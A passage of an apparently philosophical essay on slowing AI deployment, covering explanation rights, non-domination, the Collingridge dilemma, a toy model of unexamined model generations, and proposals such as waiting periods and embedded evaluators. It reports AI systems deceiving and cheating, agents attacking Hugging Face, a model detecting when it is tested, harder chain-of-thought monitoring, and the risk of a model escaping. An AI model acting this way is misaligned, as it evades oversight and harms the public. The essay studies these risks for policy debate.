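On this account, those who govern owe explanations mainly to the political community, whereas Vredenburgh's right to explanation belongs to the person whose case an institution decides. A platform company must also be able to explain its system, though not every decision, because its rules for promoting posts can affect a whole country's politics, while the removal of one post may matter little even to its writer. Lazar's standard is that explanations must give a reasonably competent citizen what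 they need to judge whether somebody is using power properly.

According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar's account requires those who govern by computer to reveal their decision rules and to show that their training data are appropriate evidence. They must also show that the system is robust and can make the right decisions for the right reasons. A bank or tax office could meet these demands by using a simple scoring formula. Nobody can yet reliably show that a large language model makes its decisions for the right reasons.

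Lazar goes further and claims that people who can't tell whether others treat them as equals don't have equal relations with them. This seems too strong. A woman whose employer keeps salaries secret may earn the same as her colleagues but have no way to check, so publicity looks more like a protection for equality than a part of it. Lazar could answer that not knowing the salaries already puts her beneath the employer, who knows them all. If publicity is only a protection, though, an auditor she trusts could check the salaries for her.

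Danaher would worry that auditors are another elite, but citizens can rely on experts for facts without letting them make the decisions. If an inspector reports that a tax program targets small shops, citizens learn something they couldn't have found out alone, and they can still decide whether they want such a program.

### Three countries

Suppose three countries use the same AI to run their power grids. One winter, the AI starts cutting power to poorer districts first, because an hour without electricity costs less in lost business there.

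In one country, an AI system runs the power grid. Every adult has taken a short course on AI, and nobody knows any more than the course taught. People soon guess that the system is designed to minimise financial losses, and they vote overwhelmingly for equal treatment. But nobody knows how to change its aim without risking a blackout. They can either put up with the power cuts or switch the system off and run the grid badly by hand. They have shared information and a way to make decisions, but they can't carry out this one.

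In another country, most people know nothing about AI, but a few hundred public inspectors understand the system well. The inspectors publish their findings, parliament can dismiss them, and a university team checks their work. They trace the power cuts to the system's objective, parliament orders a fairer one, the inspectors install it, and the university team confirms that it works. Residents only need to know that their street is dark more often than others and whom to tell. This arrangement can fail if the inspectors grow too close to the industry, because few citizens could tell from a technical report that this had happened. The university team and a free press are therefore as important as the inspectors' expertise.

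In the last country, only the company that built the system understands it and can change it. Its engineers may know more than any inspector and may fix the problem within a day to stop the bad publicity. But if the company says that equal treatment is technically impossible, nobody can contradict it. Parliament can pass a law, but it can't tell whether the company has obeyed. However well the company behaves, people are subject to its unchecked power, so they lack non-domination.

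The country with inspectors steers its grid best, even though most of its citizens understand less than those who took the course. Advanced AI today is closer to the company's country, except that AI companies don't fully understand their own models.

This comparison supports Sienicki and Sienicki's claim that meaningful agency doesn't require people to "understand every component of an infrastructure". They think people need a practical ability, through institutions, to shape important aims, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The claim leaves open how much somebody has to understand, which depends on how easily the society could manage without the component. If the grid's operators keep an older control system in working order and practise using it, they can replace an AI that nobody understands. But they need someone who can repair the AI if they have dismantled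 the old system and its staff have retired.

Sienicki and Sienicki also leave open how influence is distributed. If 40 ministers could shape, challenge and revise everything an AI did, humans would still be in charge, but nearly everyone else in the country would have no say. Lazar rules this out by requiring democratic authorisation, under which people must be able to remove the ministers who govern them.

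The argument for slower deployment depends on some people understanding the system on everyone else's behalf. The inspectors can do this because they report to the public and others can check and dismiss them. If a slowdown gave only the company's engineers more time to study their system, the grid might become safer, but parliament would still have to take the company's word for it.

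## How quickly advanced AI should be deployed

An AI company might finish training a model in March and release it in June. A hospital might then take three years to approve it for use with patients' records. P4, the premise that slower deployment would let understanding and control catch up, is about when the company releases the model. But the company could also slow the growth of capabilities by training new models less often, and a government could slow diffusion by making hospitals test each model for longer.

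Any of these can slow down while the others carry on. Companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow, and everyone could go on using the present ones and finding new uses for them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that many people who hear "slow down AI" instead imagine somebody pulling the plug on ChatGPT.

A company could also keep improving its models but withhold the new capabilities from the public, as Elon Musk suggested. This would meet P4's requirement for slower deployment but might leave people worse informed, so P4 is weakest when read literally. The company would keep learning from its best models and could use them to build better ones, while everyone else would know only the older models.

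The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic slowed both capabilities and deployment in November 2026. The company put off pre-training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The company also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. These measures don't affect how fast its existing models spread.

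### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is that people can easily change a technology only before they know much about its effects. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British policy scholar David Collingridge recalled that a royal commission in the early days of motoring thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Britain could have chosen almost any rules for cars then, but nobody could foresee smog or suburbs without shops. By the time people knew about these problems, they had built their towns and working lives around the car, and changing course was slow and expensive.

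Slower deployment keeps a technology easy to change for longer, but people don't necessarily learn what to change. A town with only a hundred cars won't learn about traffic jams, however long it waits. Staged deployment works better because one town can fill up with cars while the others watch. Collingridge put little faith in forecasting and recommended choices where people can quickly notice a mistake and easily reverse it. A hospital that followed this advice would keep some radiologists in practice at reading scans without AI, and would avoid being tied to one supplier for ten years.

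Amodei's view of the pause proposed in 2023 is a version of the dilemma. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compares studying the dangers of advanced AI with the models of 2023 to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for this.

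This argument works well for researchers but less well for everyone else. A parliament could have started hiring inspectors or writing liability rules before a dangerous model existed. Political institutions move slowly, so they had the most to gain from an early start. Some of the letter's critics in 2023, including the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that it dwelt on hypothetical threats and ignored present misuse. People could also have used the time to study that misuse.

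### A toy model of catching up

Slowing the release of AI systems can reduce the number in use that nobody fully understands, but doesn't necessarily eliminate them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a society needs 24 months to understand a generation of AI systems well enough to judge its effects, and companies release a new generation every four months. If older systems stay in use, about six generations (24 divided by 4) are in use before anyone has finished examining them. That number falls to three if companies release a new generation every eight months instead, or if researchers learn to do their work in 12 months.

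The society is better off with faster research than with slower releases. Faster research cuts the time it takes to find out what a system does from two years to one, without delaying useful systems. Slower releases leave that time at two years, although fewer new systems arrive in the meantime. But extra researchers can't speed up everything. It takes ten years to find out whether children who start writing with AI at the age of eight will be able to write without it at 18.

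Companies also withdraw old models. Suppose they withdraw each one when its third successor arrives. If a new generation arrives every four months, each model is in use for a year, so the society never understands a system that anyone is still using. If one arrives every eight months, the society finishes examining each model on the day the company withdraws it. People get to use a fully examined system only if the interval is longer than eight months.

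The result also depends on how much of what people learn about one generation applies to the next. If three quarters does, each new generation takes only six more months to understand, and the number of unexamined generations falls from six to one and a half. If nearly all of it does, as with refrigerators, the pace of release hardly matters. But if each generation is harder to understand than the last, the number of unexamined generations can rise even if companies release systems no faster.

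Some lessons from studying one AI model apply to others. For example, researchers have used the same method to look inside models from different developers. Other lessons become outdated as models change. OpenAI finds its newest model harder to monitor by reading its chain of thought than the previous one.

L also differs between groups. Engineers might need six months, a regulator 24 months, and schools ten years to change what they teach. If the interval doubled from four months to eight, the engineers would have less than one unexamined generation and the regulator would have three. The schools would still be 15 generations behind, down from 30. No slowdown that anyone has seriously proposed would let the general public catch up in this sense, so the public will have to rely on people who can.

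### The case for slowing down

Some of the strongest calls for a slower pace come from people who build AI. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026) writes that AI is "grown more than designed". Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. They therefore depend on watching what models do and think. Pachocki reports that this is getting harder, partly because newer models can do more without putting their reasoning into words. He believes no company has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

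Pachocki wants both better safety research and coordinated slowdowns. Companies would have to meet shared safety standards before continuing, and auditors, government agencies or international bodies would enforce them. He adds that people need to "preserve human agency and enshrine an intrinsic value to being human" when AI can perform most tasks. He also fears extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer can do what used to take thousands of experts.

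He doesn't define agency or explain how a slower pace would preserve it. He comes closest when he says that people must remain part of the process by which AI improves. But those people would be researchers at a few companies. Everyone else would keep some agency through them only if the researchers answered to someone outside those companies.

Jared Kaplan, one of Pachocki's rivals at Anthropic, raises a similar concern in Futurism's *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment*. He asks whether advanced AIs will "allow people to continue to have agency over their lives". Sparrow, who argues that even a friendly superintelligence would be people's master, could object to the word "allow", because a kind master's slave also has agency only by permission.

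In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need if they chose to slow the automation of AI research. The letter did not specify when they should do so. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project the following month, goes further and argues that the US government could already require companies to slow down with almost no preparation, starting with a temporary pause on improving their most capable models, including those used only internally.

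Amodei gives two reasons for his own call to slow down. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The second is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

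The speed-up may not continue smoothly. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out that AI can automate some parts of AI research much more easily than others. For example, a model may write all the code long before it can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. But a company could still outpace its inspectors by automating only part of its research.

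The philosopher Seth Lazar, a former sceptic whose work on power and explanation concerned harms that are already visible, said in 2026 that he had been wrong about the risk of losing control of AI. In a statement reproduced in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, he wrote that evidence since GPT-4 had repeatedly supported the people he used to argue with. He still doubts that AI will cause human extinction, but thinks a catastrophe for society would be bad enough.

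### Safety is one reason and agency another

Nearly everything in these texts is part of the safety argument for slowing down, which is that a capable system might do terrible and perhaps irreversible harm before anyone knows how to prevent it. Agency and meaning could give people reasons to slow down even without that danger.

The safety case for slowing down AI is separate from concerns about agency and meaning. If a researcher found a way to guarantee that AI would never harm anyone, the safety case would disappear, but a 55-year-old surgeon could still lose the work she lives for in a single year, and a town could still find that an unaccountable company decides where its buses go. If a dangerous model existed only in a laboratory and affected nobody's daily life, the safety case would be as strong as ever, but the surgeon and the town would have little to complain about.

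The two cases also call for slowing different things. Safety mainly requires slower growth in capabilities, since a model can escape or attack other systems before any customer has used it. The surgeon would gain more from slower adoption, which would let her retire or retrain before her hospital stopped needing her. A cook who has to learn a new oven every month needs fewer updates, however fast the manufacturer's research goes.

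Sometimes the two cases conflict. A company that fears its model could help someone attack a power station has reason to keep it secret and watch its users closely. But secrecy leaves the public with less understanding, and surveillance gives the company more power over its users. The cases also overlap, because a large enough catastrophe would leave no one able to carry out their plans. And if the argument about gradual disempowerment is right that people could permanently lose influence without any accident, then protecting their agency is itself a matter of safety.

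Amodei touches on this wider concern when he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slowing down would give it more time to deliberate. But he adds this only briefly to an argument about catastrophe, and that argument is not a case for slowing AI for the sake of a meaningful life.

### Illness, poverty and delay

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, people will die because of a delay. If, for illustration, more advanced AI would prevent one in ten of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a year's delay would result in six million deaths. The delay would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about one in 1,400. That is a small reduction, but nobody knows whether a year's delay would achieve it. If the delay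 benefited a more careless rival, the risk might even rise.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. In many versions of his model, even a high risk of catastrophe is worth taking. The best course is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom's advice is closer to P4 than Amodei's is, because it delays deployment more than the development of capabilities.

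Bostrom's result depends on considering only people who already exist and assuming that superintelligence could give them much longer lives. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay to protect them. Bostrom adds that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

Delay would also harm some people more than others. A medical chatbot that is right most of the time may be of little use to a woman in Munich with a good doctor nearby, and most of the people who decide how fast AI spreads also live near doctors. For a woman whose nearest doctor is a day's walk away, the chatbot may give the best advice she can get.

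The harms of delay are a stronger objection to slowing diffusion than to slowing capabilities. Rodriguez argues that existing models alone could still transform medicine and the economy, because people have barely begun to use them. A year without a more powerful model need not delay the chatbot. It might delay a new drug by less than a year, if the drug spends most of that year in trials. But if scientists can find a particular cure only with the better model, patients who need it will wait the full extra year.

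### Rival states and the power to set the pace

A country that slows down alone may fall behind. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

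How much the United States could slow down depends on its lead. *Skynet With A Press Office*, a hostile piece on the website Freedom Bunker, relays Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose each new generation takes four months and a waiting period adds three more. Three generations would then take 21 months instead of 12, and the nine-month delay could use up most or all of the lead. This is close to the worst case, because a company could do a good deal of work during each waiting period. Amodei also wants to slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips, which would preserve the lead but make cooperation harder.

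Rivalry gives governments less reason to hurry deployment than to hurry training, since a state that keeps a powerful model away from consumers still has the model. Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI, by securing computer systems and stopping rogue agents. That argument supports giving the models to people who protect hospitals and power grids, but not putting them in everyone's phone. Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*, an Italian commentary, objects more broadly that Pachocki presents ever-larger models almost as a law of nature, which distracts readers from asking who decided to speed up and who pays for it.

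Slowing deployment also gives power to whoever sets the pace. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to keep out new competitors. Le Pogam has a commercial interest in light regulation, but republican theorists such as Pettit would take his point about officials seriously. An agency that could forbid a model without giving reasons or allowing appeals would dominate the people who wanted to build or use it.

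Other critics fear that the companies will control the officials. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, who agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says that Anthropic should be judged by its actions. He notes that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had supported would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. A market leader also stands to gain if its competitors slow down. Anthropic delayed its own model by six weeks, which is some evidence of sincerity but a small sacrifice.

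People outside the United States have even less say over the pace of deployment. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes giving the power to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any single coalition, and giving the states most exposed to the risks a central role in setting standards. This would make the pace less dependent on a few rich countries, but it would take years to arrange unless China and the United States found it easier to agree.

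### People who want it now

Some adults want the newest AI and are willing to accept the risk. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog would rather have a tool that can do anything, and be liable for what he does with it, than one that restricts how he can use it. If autonomy includes choosing one's own tools, denying him that tool reduces his autonomy to protect other people's.

His argument is strong when the risks fall mainly on him. A patient with a rare and fatal disease may reasonably ask a barely tested model to suggest treatments, much as patients volunteer for drug trials. The argument is much weaker when the risks fall on other people. If someone used a model to make a dangerous virus, holding that person liable would do little for those who had caught it. Another comment in the same discussion points out that AI systems may soon run themselves, leaving no human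 user to bear the liability.

One could also argue that nobody needs to slow AI down, because people adopt it slowly anyway. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will take decades to spread through the economy. Organisations have to change procedures, train staff and meet safety rules before they can use a new method for anything important. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange the whole building around them. On this view, a hospital's three years of hesitation already give its staff and regulators time to learn.

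This is a good reply to the worry that daily life will change before anyone can adapt. It is less reassuring about safety, because AI systems can do harm without being widely adopted, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked another company. It also overlooks how quickly software can change. After a hospital has spent three years carefully adopting an AI system, the supplier may replace the underlying model overnight, and what the hospital learned will be about a system it no longer has.

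### Who would understand or control more

Whether a measure supports P4 depends on who gains understanding or control from it. Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei says in The Indian Express that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows the practices it claims to. METR began this work at Anthropic after the two reached an agreement in October 2026.

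Embedded evaluators improve understanding among a small group of people outside the company. The public benefits only if the evaluators can publish their findings, and nobody gains control unless someone can act on those findings. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But bank supervisors have the backing of a public authority, while a nonprofit invited in by a company must rely mainly on its reputation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the companies have already given less access than promised because they also have trade secrets to protect.

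Amodei also proposes mandatory audits and independent tests, with a government authority able to block models it considers unsafe. That authority would have more control over releases than any evaluator has. But to use that control well, it would need to understand the models' dangers, which requires tests it could trust. Rodriguez reports that testers found GPT-6 Astra could tell around half the time that they were testing it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, warn that regulators who can't reliably judge a model's dangers may end up giving the companies' work a stamp of approval.

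A speed limit avoids some of this difficulty because it applies whether or not anyone has found a danger. Amodei suggests that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop its successors, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. If a 90-day wait added a full three months to each generation in the toy model, the number of unexamined generations would fall from six to about three and a half. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would leave it between five and six. Common Dreams also quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says the proposed waiting periods would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

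The company's own researchers would be the first to learn from such a wait. Other people would learn something too if evaluators evaluated the model during the same weeks and published their results. Governments could instead limit the computing power a company may use to train one model. Officials might find that easier to check, but Rodriguez points out that companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

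A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 goes further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Sparrow's argument supports the permanent ban more directly than it supports a slower pace, since a superintelligence would still be a master if it arrived ten years later. A ban would give up whatever cures only a superintelligence could find, and it would need either other countries' agreement or some way to stop them from building one.

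Public deliberation could spread control more widely than these measures. Rodriguez says that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but a legislator can't tell from that figure whether they object to new models, changes at work or the chatbot on their children's phones. A citizens' assembly could find out. It might let a hundred randomly chosen people question engineers, nurses and company heads over several weekends, and require parliament to respond to their recommendations. Only those hundred people would learn much directly, but they could consider what society wants AI for, which tests of models can't settle.

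Deliberation is also the measure that gains most from a slower pace, because a year of meetings and votes is of limited use if the system under discussion disappears after four months. Amodei says any federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave American states free to go further. Voters would then have a second say in their own state, somewhat larger than the one they have nationally. Companies would face more conflicting rules, but people could see how different rules worked.

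The right to opt out would give control directly to individuals, even if they understood nothing about the system. A patient could ask for a diagnosis from a human doctor, or a tenant could insist that a person read her application. Most Americans in the Pew Research Center's surveys wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and this right would give them some. The right would mean little if the hospital had dismissed the doctors who can work without AI, or if patients who opted out had to wait a year. Slower diffusion would give hospitals and landlords time to make sure a working alternative remained. Opting out would do almost nothing for safety, though, because a patient who refused an AI diagnosis would still be exposed to a cyberattack on the hospital.
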